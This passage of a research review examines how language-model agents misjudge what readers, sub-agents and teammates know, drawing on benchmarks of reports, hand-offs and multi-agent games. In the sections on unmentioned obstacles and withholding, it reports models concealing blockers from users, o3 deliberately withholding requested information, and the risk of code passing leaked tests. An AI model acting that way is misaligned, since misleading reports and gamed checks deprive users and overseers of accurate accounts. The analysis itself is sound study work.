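Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested action directly, with a game that is closer to an agent's decision about what to report. The model, a teammate and some opponents are in a room where people put objects into containers and move them. Anyone who leaves the room misses what happens while they are away. At the end, the model learns, for example, that its teammate will be asked to name what is in the bag. The model can tell a player what a container holds, ask a player, or pass. A correct answer earns the team a point, and telling or asking loses the team half a point. The model should therefore speak up only if the teammate's information is wrong. A model that over-attributed knowledge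 to its teammate would pass when the teammate needed to be told.

Ackerman ran the game with 28 models and 10 people. The people did well throughout. When models had to act without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, but several newer ones matched the people at judging what a teammate knew. When models could reason first, the best were nearly perfect.

Without reasoning, models tended to tell the person who had to answer, even when that person was an opponent or a teammate who already had the right answer. If models assumed by default that everybody knows what they know, they would tell people too little, not too much, so these errors are fair evidence that they don't. However, the game specifies the one container that matters and offers "tell" as a move, while an agent that has made 41 tool calls has to notice for itself which of its findings the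 reader is missing.

The models were much worse at recognizing their own ignorance. If a model left the room while others stayed behind, the contents of the bag might have changed, so it should ask. Without reasoning, no model did clearly better than chance at this. The weakness also appeared when models were asked directly about knowledge, rather than having to choose a move. Six of them were right about the teammate's knowledge 95 percent of the time, but about their own only 61.5 percent of the time. This failure resembles that of the clinician who never asks what the surgeon's notes contain. In a joint task, it could do as much damage as over-attribution, and an observer who saw only the failed result might easily confuse the two.

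When Ackerman replaced the story with a plain list of who knew what, the models' average accuracy rose from 53 to 92 percent on their own knowledge and from 64 to 97 percent on telling a teammate's false belief from a true one. So the models understood the rules and could act on beliefs that were written down for them. Ackerman concludes that their weakness is keeping track of beliefs in a form they can use, which agrees fairly well with the effect of the reminder on Llama.

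#### The same gap in a simulated household

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of agents, usually three, in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. The team must move objects or open and close things, and at the end each agent answers questions about what the others know. On the harder tasks, seven models answered an average of 45 percent of these questions correctly but succeeded in only about 5 percent of their attempts at the tasks. No model completed the same task in all three tries.

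Lack of physical skill is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers kept only the tasks that the agents could complete when every agent had all the private information. But the size of the gap is partly due to how they built the harder set, which they generated mainly from examples that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, the gap was reversed for Google's Gemini-Flash, which completed 42.5 percent of its attempts but answered only 27.5 percent of the questions correctly.

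Juneja and colleagues read 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to problems with who knew what. In seven of the 40, an agent had a fact that its partner needed but sent it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its own part without making sure that the teammate who needed to know about it knew. One team, for instance, opened the fridge and never told the agents whose success depended on knowing it was open. An agent could behave this way because it assumed the others knew or because it had used its messages on something else, and the audit does not distinguish between these explanations.

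### Models of late 2026

The newest models handle most simple cases well. When role-playing characters, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 relied almost entirely on what those characters could perceive. Both still struggle with nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben believes about Carla's plans. On the 1,800 questions in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.1 percent with step-by-step prompting. HOPTRACE, a more structured method, raised both scores to about 71 percent. The main runs did not use extended reasoning, so these figures may understate what the models can do with it.

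Models can still state what others believe without using that information well. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), a Claude model correctly identified all 455 beliefs that agents held in 91 stories, but found the best plan in only 309 of the 455 matching cases. These failures may also reflect poor planning, since a planner can know exactly what everyone believes and still choose an inefficient route. In a comparison on 335 cases, supplying the beliefs in text raised Claude's count of best plans from 232 to 259, leaving 76 cases in which it still missed the best plan. A Gemini model found the best plan in all 335 cases, but failed three household episodes in which it had to coordinate as events unfolded.

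Claude also reported people's beliefs more accurately after following a route it had chosen (94 percent) than after following one the experimenters supplied (69 percent). Gemini made no errors in either case. If Claude's result holds more widely, an agent that takes over a half-finished job might have a poorer idea of what the others have seen than one that did the work from the beginning.

*Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams whose members differ in what they can perceive, communicate and do. Its coders looked for five kinds of failure to take a teammate's perspective and found at least one in all but 18 of 771 lost episodes. The most common, in 74 percent of the losses, was to guess what a teammate's symbol meant and then act on the guess or pass it on as fact. An agent that does this is mistaken about its teammate's private context and too confident in its own reading of the message. References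 with no basis in what the team shared, which look more like the "R07" problem, appeared in 13 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's losses and in at least 48 percent of every other model's.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was also one of the models that rarely leaked in Zhang's scenes. Perhaps the skill carries over from playing a character to working with a team, although one model is weak evidence for that. The percentages in *Sanzaru* cover only lost episodes, and the coders marked failures whether or not they caused the loss, so winning teams may have made many of the same mistakes.

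## Reports, instructions and hand-offs written for readers who lack the agent's context

In ordinary work, agents report to the person who set a task, brief sub-agents and leave summaries for whoever continues the job. Unlike in the games above, the text is usually the only evidence of what the agent assumed. To distinguish over-attribution from other causes of similar omissions, researchers therefore have to look at what information is missing, which readers needed it and what kind of work the agent had just done.

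### Replies that the requester cannot use

Jiang and colleagues, who collected the "R07" reply, also measured how common such replies are. They had eight models work on four projects: finding mislabeled examples in a dataset, answering questions about long documents, pricing a subscription, and redesigning a software product's onboarding. In each project, a scripted requester sent every model the same 15 messages over three sessions. The system prompt instructed the agent to keep a notes file but did not specify who would read its replies.

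The researchers judged the 480 replies by having Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the requester. The model is given only what the requester has seen. It first lists the questions that must be answered to understand the reply, such as which paper "R07" is, and links each to a phrase in the text. It then searches the whole reply and the shared record for the answers, and it must quote the passage that contains each one. If it can't find such a passage, the phrase counts as an information gap. File names don't count as gaps, because the requester can open the file. A reply fails if it has a gap, is in the wrong language or contains no sentence that answers the request.

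Five people with research backgrounds in different fields labeled 300 replies after reading only what the requester had seen. The reader model agreed with their majority verdict on 82 percent of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.60, and the individual annotators scored between 0.57 and 0.68 against the other four. The model is therefore about as reliable as a single annotator. It is slightly stricter than the majority, failing 205 replies compared with 191.

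In the main study, 258 of the 480 replies failed, or 54 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, failing on 30 percent, and Claude Opus 5 did worst, failing on 82 percent. The other six models failed on 48 to 65 percent. A reply could fail in several ways at once:

| What went wrong | Example | Share of failed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to material the requester has not seen | "R03", an entry in the literature index | 46.1% |
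| Label the agent coined during its work | `crn_hierbm25_L` | 42.2% |
| Request not answered | A list of changes with no result | 28.3% |
| Established term left unexplained | "CUPED", a statistical method used in A/B tests | 23.6% |
| Wrong language | | 6.6% |
| Missing background | Two scores compared with no sample size | 1.6% |

The last figure probably reflects the method more than the agents, because readers can ask about an unexplained label like "R03" but not about a failed experiment they never heard of. A separate check against the agents' work records, at 256 points in the same projects, found that replies omitted an average of 0.68 key results each. The agents may have left some of these out just to be brief.

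Brevity is a poor explanation for the undefined labels that agents coin. Claude Opus 5's median reply was 2,645 characters long and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 2,552, but 65 percent of Opus 5's failed replies contained a coined label and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed replies did. An agent can evidently report this kind of work at about the same length without such labels.

Replies that followed three or more tool-calling turns failed 70 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent after one or two and 48 percent after none. Part of this difference comes from the mix of models, since the two with the highest failure rates also took the most turns. But in six of the eight models, replies after three or more turns failed more often than replies after none. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 20 to 54 percent. Over-attribution would produce this pattern, because an agent that has done more work has more private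 context to mistake for shared context. Habit would too, because the agent has had longer to get used to its own names for things.

The researchers traced 198 coined labels back through the agents' contexts. About 24 percent first appeared in a file the agent had written, 6 percent in what it had typed into a tool, and 23 percent in memory loaded at the start of a later session. When a label comes from memory, the notes probably don't record whether the requester has ever seen it. Summaries that replace a long history could cause a similar problem, because they can remove the messages that would show whether the agent explained a term. In these cases the agent may have lost track of what its reader knows.

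In other cases, habit seems the more likely cause. When Jiang and colleagues told the agents that the requester had not seen their work, the failure rate barely changed (discussed with the other interventions below). If an agent wrote "R07" only because it thought the requester had seen the index, being told otherwise should have stopped it.

### Obstacles that go unmentioned

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

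This could be the same error. The agent knows from its private context that the file is missing, and the user needs to know too, but the agent leaves it out of the report. If the user supplied the folder, the agent might even assume the user already knows what is in it. But the agent may also have a motive for not mentioning an obstacle, which it doesn't have for leaving "R07" undefined. Training may have rewarded reports that look like success, and mentioning the missing file makes a report look less successful.

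OpenAI classifies the behavior as deception. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers it under the heading "Blocker Deception", and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test with a broken search tool under avoiding deceptive interactions with users. If the classification is right, the agent is deliberately withholding information rather than misjudging what the user knows.

How often an agent omits obstacles from its reports can't alone show whether it is concealing them or overestimating what the reader knows, but two comparisons would help. An agent that overestimates the reader's knowledge should omit welcome and unwelcome findings about equally often, while one that conceals should mostly omit the unwelcome ones. An experimenter could also show the user the error message in half the cases, tell the agent when the user has seen it, and compare how often the agent leaves it out.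 Without such evidence, concealment explains the omissions at least as well as overestimating the reader's knowledge does.

### Instructions for sub-agents

Before any work begins, an agent briefing a sub-agent has to decide what the sub-agent needs. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 110 scenarios. In one, a model sets up five agents to solve mathematical optimization problems: a theorist that writes an analysis in one file, a coder that writes a program in another, a reviewer for each, and a dispatcher that alternates between the two pairs. The model receives a description of this arrangement and a shuffled list of information, and must give each agent only what it needs. For instance, the instruction to end every turn with a short report should go to the four working agents but not to the dispatcher, which receives the reports.

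Every scenario also includes a distractor, usually a piece of advice on writing prompts, such as using consistent names for tags. The advice helps the model write the instructions, but the sub-agents don't need it. The model does each scenario twice, once by listing the numbers of the items that each sub-agent should get and once by writing the actual prompts. It passes only if every sub-agent receives everything it needs and nothing else.

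Across 33 models, the average pass rate was 17.2 percent. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 62.0 percent, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at 42.7 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.9 percent. The study of replies also tested four of these models, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the four in both studies.

These pass rates make the models look worse than they are. An average scenario has about 13 correct placements (one item given to one sub-agent), and a single mistake fails the whole scenario. When listing numbers, Opus 4.8 gave the sub-agents 95 percent of what they needed but passed only 18 percent of the time.

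#### Leaving out and passing on too much

Over-attribution would lead a model to leave out things a sub-agent needs, while passing on too much points the other way, as it did in Ackerman's game. The published figures allow a comparison of the two. Let *C* be the share of needed placements that the model made, *P* the share of its placements that were needed, and *N* the number needed per scenario. Then

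missing = *N*(1 − *C*)

extra = *N* · *C* · (1 − *P*) / *P*

For GPT-5.5, *C* and *P* were both 0.962 when it listed numbers, and it made 0.491 extra placements per scenario, which gives *N* ≈ 12.9. The other entries follow from each model's own *C* and *P*:

| Placements per scenario | Missing, listing numbers | Extra, listing numbers | Missing, writing prompts | Extra, writing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
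| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Average of 33 models | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

When models listed numbers, omissions and additions were about equally common. Excluding GPT-5.4 nano, a very weak model that made more than a quarter of all the extra placements, the averages were 1.8 missing and 1.6 extra. When models wrote prompts, omissions were more than twice as common as additions, and 24 of the 33 models left out more than they added.

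The shift toward omission in the written prompts is suggestive, but it may partly reflect the scoring method and the model's instructions. The scoring program identifies items by their distinctive phrases, so it can count a good paraphrase as an omission, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, although it agreed with human labels on 99.4 percent of 716 test cases. The scenarios also include an instruction to give each agent only what it needs, which encourages the model to leave things out.

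The extra items are hard to explain if models generally assume that the reader already knows what they know. More than half of the extra items in the written prompts were the distractor. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that models do not reason from the sub-agent's point of view. That seems right, but the models misjudge what the sub-agent needs rather than what it knows. The model passes on advice that is useful to itself, which is closer to egocentric projection than to over-attribution. Too much information can also do harm. For example, a coder that receives the reviewer's private tests can write a program that passes them without solving the problem.

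Models were especially prone to omit background that several sub-agents needed. Depending on how the scenario arranged the roles, they omitted it for 12 to 39 percent of the agents that produce the work and 17 to 45 percent of the agents that review it. The rate was higher for reviewers in nine of the ten arrangements. Both kinds of agent start out knowing equally little, so a model that believed its sub-agents already had the background would omit it for both at about the same rate. It seems more likely that models wrongly judged that reviewers could do without it.

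Models did not consistently score lower on the prompts than on the lists. GPT-5.4 fell from 25.5 percent on the lists to 2.3 percent on the prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 5.9 to 25.5 percent. Sun and colleagues also asked three smaller models to write out which items each sub-agent needed, and why, before writing the prompts. This did not raise any model's pass rate. A ready-made list had helped a great deal in Ackerman's game, but here the models had to work out the list themselves.

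#### An instruction inside the file it tells the agent to open

Some models make a mistake in these prompts that looks much more like over-attribution. They put the instruction to read a file inside the file itself. Suppose a planning agent writes a plan in `PLAN.md` for a coding agent to follow, and the only sentence telling the coder to open the file is on its first line. The coder can't see the instruction until it has opened the file, and by then it no longer needs it. Sun and colleagues call this a bootstrap paradox.

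The model that wrote the instruction could see it the whole time, but the arrangement works only if the coder can see it too. A mistaken belief about what the coder needed does not explain this well, because the model plainly thought the coder needed the instruction. Careless filing could still explain it, if the model put everything about `PLAN.md` in one place without thinking about the coder. Sun and colleagues do not report how often this mistake occurs, so the example does not show how common over-attribution is. They also did not run the sub-agents, some of which might have opened the file anyway.

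### Summaries that keep the fact and lose the rule

A hand-off summary has to serve a reader who will probably never see the original. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined what such summaries lose. Their 36 invented cases come from settings such as scheduling, personnel and medical administration. In each, agents exchange facts that the next agent needs and rules for handling sensitive information. For example, one agent may learn that a person is busy at a certain time because of an appointment with an immigration lawyer, and that the meeting coordinator must not hear about the appointment.

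A model then wrote a hand-off, and a second model scored every fact and rule in it: 1 if preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent. The scores for GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen3-32B were as follows:

| Hand-off | Rules that survived | Facts that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary range of formats | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| At most 40 words | 0.71 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
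| At most 25 words | 0.56 to 0.69 | 0.97 to 1.00 |

Under a 25-word limit, between 25 and 39 percent of the rules disappeared entirely, but none of the needed facts did. A stronger flagship model lost rules at a similar rate under the same limit, scoring 0.53 for rules and 0.98 for facts. The loss was worse in 493 records of agents' work that other researchers had written, where compression reduced the score for rules to 0.28.

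The writer dropped mainly the rules, and mainly when space was short, so it seems to have ranked facts above rules. Over-attribution doesn't explain this selectivity. Only the writer had seen the time of the meeting and the rule about the lawyer, so if it had treated its context as shared, it would have dropped both kinds of material.

It is unclear why rules rank lower. Wang and colleagues suspected that models treat facts as substance and rules as framing, so they changed the rules' label from "context" to "instructions" without changing their wording. The survival score rose in some cases and fell in others, by at most about 0.07. Telling the model more forcefully which material to keep helped Qwen3-32B but did not reliably help DeepSeek-R1-32B.

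Whatever the cause, the next agent can rarely correct the problem. When the original conversation contained no rule about a sensitive fact, only 3 of 40 hand-offs added any caution, though nearly all passed the fact on. An agent that receives a fact with no warning attached has little reason to treat it as secret, and in Wang and colleagues' tests the agent usually disclosed it. A vague hint such as "use discretion" protected the fact little better than no rule. Such a hint probably makes much more sense to a writer who remembers what it refers to than to a reader who doesn't know.

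Losses can also build up over successive hand-offs. In a test with three, where each agent recalled only part of what it had received, the score for rules fell by a further 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-32B between the first hand-off and the third. When each agent received the whole previous hand-off, the decline was small and could have been due to chance.

### What it costs to take over another agent's work

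Missing context creates extra work even when nobody leaks a secret or misunderstands a name, because an agent that takes over a task has to rediscover what the previous agent learned. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured this by interrupting a coding agent during 75 programming tasks. They froze the files at up to three points per task and had another agent continue from each point. Some successors received only the files and the original request. Others also received either the first agent's full log or notes that the first agent had written from it.

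The table gives the median number of events, meaning actions and tool results, that each successor needed. The first agent always ran on Qwen3.6-27B.

| Successor | Files only | Files and full log | Files and summary notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99 | 41 | 53 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49 | 21 | 33 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 175 | 73 | 123 |

Successors without the log mainly had to do more work. Those with the log also solved 6 to 15 percentage points more tasks, but the gains from notes were clear only for Devstral. Having only the files was the greatest disadvantage when the first agent had seen a test fail and changed its code in response, since the files contain the change but not the reason for it.

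The experimenters took the log away, so these results measure the effect of missing context, not how often agents fail to pass it on. The notes are better evidence of how well agents write. Short notes gave successors between half and four-fifths of the saving that the full log did, although the log made the opening prompt about nine times as long. So an agent asked to write for a successor can convey a good part of what matters.

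Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) found in *The Handoff Tax* that whether an agent should share everything depends on which model takes over. They switched between a cheaper and a stronger model partway through programming tasks, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model always kept the edited files, but they varied how much of the earlier history it saw. The percentages below measure how far the combined run's success rate rose from the cheaper model's (0) toward the stronger model's (100).

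| Who takes over | Full history | Summary by the first model | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 from Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| Sol from Luna | 36% | 40% | 84% |
| Haiku 4.5 from Opus 4.7 | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| Luna from Sol | 79% | 72% | 53% |

The weaker model did much better when given the stronger one's history, but the stronger model did better without the weaker one's. For the Claude pair, passing the full history to Opus cost an average of $1.61 per task, whereas throwing away Haiku's work and restarting with Opus cost $0.90 and solved more tasks. Ganz and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

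One possible reason is that the stronger model repeats the weaker one's mistakes. How the successor receives the history may also matter. KC and Budathoki's successors received the log as a record of another agent's work, with an instruction to check it before relying on it. In Ganz and colleagues' full-history condition, the successor was not told that the model had changed, and nothing marked the earlier reasoning in its context as another model's. An agent in that position could be wrong about its own past as well as about its reader. In either case, an omission is not always a mistake, so counting what a hand-off leaves out can overstate how badly the writer judged its reader.

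The companies that build these systems know about the problem. Anthropic's advice on what to include in a sub-agent's prompt, described at the start, is in effect a list of what a parent agent might forget its sub-agent lacks. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that each time its coding agent Codex summarized a long session, the summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. With Astra, Codex can instead keep notes as it works and search its earlier context for requirements and test results that the notes leave out.

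Search should help an agent that knows something is missing. It helps less with the losses that Wang and colleagues found. If an agent's notes contain the lawyer's appointment but no sign that a rule ever applied to it, the agent has no reason to look for one.

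## Joint tasks in which each agent holds part of the information

In a joint task, experimenters split the facts relevant to a decision among several agents and let them exchange messages. The agents can therefore still bring out a missing fact, whereas an agent that takes over finished notes usually can't question their author. To see whether the missing facts came out, experimenters compare the outcome with a full-information baseline, which is the performance on the same task when one agent, or every agent, sees all the facts.

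Teams whose members each hold only some of the facts usually fall far short of this baseline. Over-attribution could cause this gap, but so could inaccurate messages, careless reading and limits on message length.

### A hidden profile

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) uses a design from social psychology called the hidden profile. The facts shared by the whole group favor a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold. The paper's benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks. In one, four agents play the leaders of a village threatened by floods and must agree on where to evacuate.

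| Destination | What all four agents know | What one agent each knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there, and its hotels have supplies | The river is just below the bridge (agent 1); a dam upstream will release water in a minute (agent 2) |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there, and it offers shelter and volunteers | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel (agent 3); a massive fire blocks the truck (agent 4) |
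| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there, a mudslide blocks the trails, and the school lacks privacy | Nothing |

North Hill looks worst based on the facts that all the agents share. But agents 1 and 2 could work out together that the bridge is about to flood, and agents 3 and 4 could work out that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves only the driveway to North Hill. None of the four private facts means much by itself. Agent 3 might leave out the truck because it seems unimportant, without assuming that the others know about it.

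Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time when they had all the facts, but only 30.1 percent when the facts were split among them, even after discussion. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with split facts, at 67 percent, compared with 98 percent when it had all of them. The models date from 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. People also find hidden profiles hard. On three of the tasks, people in groups of four with split facts were right 39 percent of the time after a 15-minute chat, compared with 60 percent when they had all the facts from the start.

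A group can fail in this way even if its members have no beliefs about what the others know. Suppose each of the four agents independently mentions each fact it holds in its first message with probability 0.3. A fact that all four hold comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, about 76 percent, while a fact that only one holds comes up 30 percent of the time. The chance that all four private facts come up is 0.3⁴, less than 1 percent. More rounds would help only if the group hasn't already settled on East Town.

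HiddenBench also fails to meet a condition for testing over-attribution, because the agents do not learn whether their facts differ from anyone else's. An agent that assumes everyone received the same briefing is wrong, but nothing in its context contradicts the assumption. Li and colleagues varied this for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three tasks:

| Condition | Correct choices after discussion |
|---|---|
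| Standard instructions | 23% |
| Agents learn that their information differs | 37% |
| Agents receive an instruction to share everything | 47% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 97% |

GPT-4.1 could use the facts once they were shared. The rise in correct choices from 23 to 37 percent may show the effect of correcting a mistaken assumption, though the evidence comes from only three tasks. Agents that had learned that their information differed still chose wrongly 63 percent of the time, so most of the failure must have another cause. One possible cause is the standard prompt, which asks for only one or two sentences per message.

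### Teams that fail with everything in view

The baseline in HiddenBench is an agent that does not have to talk to anyone. VanderHoeven and colleagues included a baseline in which the agents must talk but no information about the goal is private. In their task, three directors each see one side of a target structure of large Lego blocks. The directors write instructions to a builder, which can place or remove one block per turn. Everyone sees the board, and a game lasts 20 turns.

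A builder that saw all three sides and worked alone finished with 92.2 percent of the structure in place on GPT-4.1-mini and 93.4 percent on GPT-5.4-mini. When a whole team saw all three sides, it finished with only 39.9 and 45.9 percent, respectively.

Many boards started partly built, so the gain since the start is more informative. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the lone builder gained 62.4 percentage points, the fully informed team gained 10.1, and a team in which each director saw only its own side gained 5.8. The lone builder therefore gained 56.6 points more than the team with split views. Most of that gap, 52.3 points, was already present between the lone builder and the fully informed team, in which no agent had private information about the goal.

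This comparison probably overstates how much communicating hurts performance, because the lone builder also received a list of three legal moves each turn, drawn from the real target structure. The difference between 10.1 and 5.8 points is also within the margin of error. Even so, the fully informed teams made little progress, although a director cannot over-attribute knowledge of the structure to a builder that can see all of it. The performance gap between a team and a lone, fully informed agent therefore does not measure over-attribution.

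The directors' messages also seem to have contributed to the failures. Directors sometimes misdescribed their own side, and the builder's moves succeeded more often when the message gave the right color, size and layer. Some directors kept asking for changes to a side that was already complete. VanderHoeven and colleagues rank inaccuracy as the most damaging fault, followed by irrelevance, the wrong amount of information, and ambiguity. But they measured the amount of information by message length, which detects padding better than omission, so their ranking leaves open how much damage missing facts do.

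### What the format carries, what the sender selects and what the receiver uses

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, propose three requirements for locating such failures. The message format must be able to carry enough information for the decision (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant facts (selection), and the receiver must use them correctly (utilization).

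Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. Both types are equally likely. If the agents exchange only their estimates of whether the order is right, each will honestly report 50 percent, whatever it has seen, and neither will learn anything. Exchanging the names of the connectors settles the matter at once. Chu and Shen measure the loss as

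Δ = *H*(*Y* | *S*, *P*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*)

where *Y* is the correct answer, *S* is what everyone knows, *P* is the set of honest estimates and *U* is all the private facts. *H* is the uncertainty that remains about *Y*. In the example, the estimates leave a coin toss and the facts leave no doubt, so Δ is log 2, or one bit. On 60 harder cases of this kind, which also involved capacity and temperature, combining the estimates gave 44 correct answers with each of three small open models. Passing on the facts gave 60.

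Choosing what to send matters when the sender doesn't know what the receiver needs. In a lookup task, one agent has an error code and another has the manual. Under a 64-token limit, sending as much of the manual as would fit led to 74 correct answers in 100. When the agent with the code spoke first, two Qwen models got all 100 right.

Receivers can also fail when they have all the information they need. Qwen3.5-27B received the code and a complete manual of 1,024 entries in a compact notation, but answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It got all 25 right when it could reason for longer.

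Over-attribution can only cause errors in what the sender chooses to include. If an experimenter allows agents to send only probabilities, information is lost however well the sender understands the receiver. If the receiver has the fact and misuses it, the sender's beliefs about the receiver did not cause the error. Agents that talk freely choose their own format, but the sender then also has to select and explain any notation or abbreviation it uses.

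Chu and Shen's audit of messages shows that faulty selection has many other causes. In 32 of 50 lookup exchanges, Google's small model Gemma-4-E4B never passed on the error code, almost always because it sent an empty message. It may have assumed that its partner could see the code, or not understood its role. In another test, the first speaker had three relevant facts but was advised to send at most two. Qwen3.5-27B left out the required temperature in 40 of 60 discussions. With more room and looser advice, the same model sent enough to get all 60 cases right, so its omissions came from the limit, not a belief about the reader.

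### Facts and conventions that agents do not send

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a pair a copy of the same six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden. Together the copies showed the whole maze, and the agents had to agree on every move. As a baseline, a single agent attempted the maze from both partial maps, so it had to combine the information but not discuss it. This isolates the effect of communication better than the baseline in HiddenBench. Of the 32 models, about a third did worse with two partial maps than with one complete map. Nearly all did worse again when paired with a copy of themselves.

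In one exchange, two copies of xAI's Grok 3 misunderstood each other because they ordered coordinates differently. The first agent gave positions as row, then column, without saying so, and the second read them as column, then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so they didn't reveal the mismatch. The second agent reported a wall at (1,2), where the first agent's map showed an open path, and suggested moving to (2,1) instead. The first agent accepted the wall "even though it appears as a path on mine", apologized, and agreed to (2,1), which in its own notation was the wall's actual position.

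Each agent used its own convention as if the other already shared it. Over-attribution could explain this, though an agent might also leave its notation unstated out of habit. The two agents read the same numbers differently even though they were copies of one model.

In its first message, OpenAI's o3 stated that row 0, column 0 was the top-left corner, listed every cell on its map, and asked about the cells it couldn't see. GPT-4.1-mini said only which way it could move and asked what its partner saw near the start. When the two models worked on mazes together, they covered an average of 77 percent of the shortest route if o3 spoke first and 62 percent if GPT-4.1-mini did. The same models took part in both orders, so their ability to solve mazes does not explain the difference. A good opening gives the partner a notation to copy, and Davidson and colleagues found that even o3 tended to imitate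 a vague first message.

#### Sharing everything

An agent that sends everything it knows doesn't have to choose what to share. In *AsymPuzl*, Cadet, Koh and Chin (2025) had two agents, Alice and Bob, reconstruct a row of colored shapes. Alice knew only the order of the shapes, and Bob knew only the color of each shape. GPT-5 and Claude 4 solved every puzzle, with up to 20 pieces. The agents usually did this by telling each other everything they knew in the first two turns. GPT-4o solved all the puzzles when one agent had both sets of clues, but only 43 percent of five-piece puzzles when the clues were split between two agents that received no feedback.

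The perfect scores show that these models can pool information when it fits in a message. They are weak evidence that the models kept track of what their partner lacked, because a model can succeed without doing so by sharing everything. An agent with hundreds of tool outputs usually cannot share them all.

Some of the clearest signs of over-attribution in a joint task come from weaker models. With an early version of the prompt, some agents did not share their information. Cadet and colleagues suspected that these agents thought their partner could see their actions as well as their messages, so they added to the prompt that the partner would receive only the message. They do not report how much this helped. In a conversation between two copies of GPT-4o, Alice asked Bob to confirm that his arrangement matched hers, as though he could see hers. He could not, and replied with an order that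 contradicted the one Alice had given. Alice's request makes little sense unless she assumed Bob could see what she saw, so brevity and withholding are poor explanations. But this is a single conversation, and GPT-4o is an old model.

#### Telling the wrong teammate

In *Sanzaru*, discussed earlier with the controlled tests, teams of three agents have to defuse a bomb by cutting the right wire. One agent sees the bomb and can speak but cannot hear. Another has the manual and can hear but communicates only through hand symbols. The third can cut the wires and speak but cannot see. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 90 percent of the puzzles when it worked alone with all the views, the manual and the cutters, while a team of three copies solved 41 percent.

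Coders attributed about 60 percent of the 771 losses, across seven models, to communication. One of their categories, omission, covers cases in which an agent tells a fact to a teammate who has no use for it and never tells the one who needs it. Over-attribution could cause this wrong choice of recipient if the agent thought the teammate who needed the fact already knew it. The other communication categories cover cases in which the team never gave its hand symbols a meaning, a teammate misunderstood a symbol, or the team's method was too slow. In one example, the agent with the manual signaled "wire 3", its teammate took the sign to mean "yes", and the bomb went off.

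Agents also tried to reach teammates through senses those teammates lacked, such as by speaking to the one that could not hear, even though their instructions described the roles. The simulator notified them when a message did not arrive. Reminding GPT-5.6 Luna that messages travel only through senses the recipient has did not raise its success rate. The reminder should have helped if the agents had simply been unaware of the restriction.

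#### Withholding what a partner has asked for

Some agents fail to pass on a fact even when they have clear evidence that their partner lacks it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model complete tasks that each required four pieces of information. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could request and send pieces at no cost, and were told to maximize the group's total revenue. A request shows that the requester lacks the piece, so an agent that ignores it is very unlikely to be doing so because it thinks the requester already has the piece.

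Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent of the best possible result, o3-mini reached 50 percent and o3 only 17 percent. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could ask for information and complete the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached 15 percent. They conclude that o3 was withholding information. The private thoughts that agents wrote before acting included explicit decisions to do so.

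The result for o3-mini complicates this account. Its score fell from 50 to 17 percent when software made the requests, although in ordinary play it had sent truthful information at about 95 percent of the rate at which requests arrived. If automating requests only removed the work of asking, it should not have lowered the score. The software asked every listed holder for every missing piece each round, which may have flooded the agents with messages. The experiment still shows that an agent can fail to give a partner a fact for reasons unrelated to what it thinks the partner knows. A count of unsent facts would not distinguish these failures from Alice's mistake about Bob.

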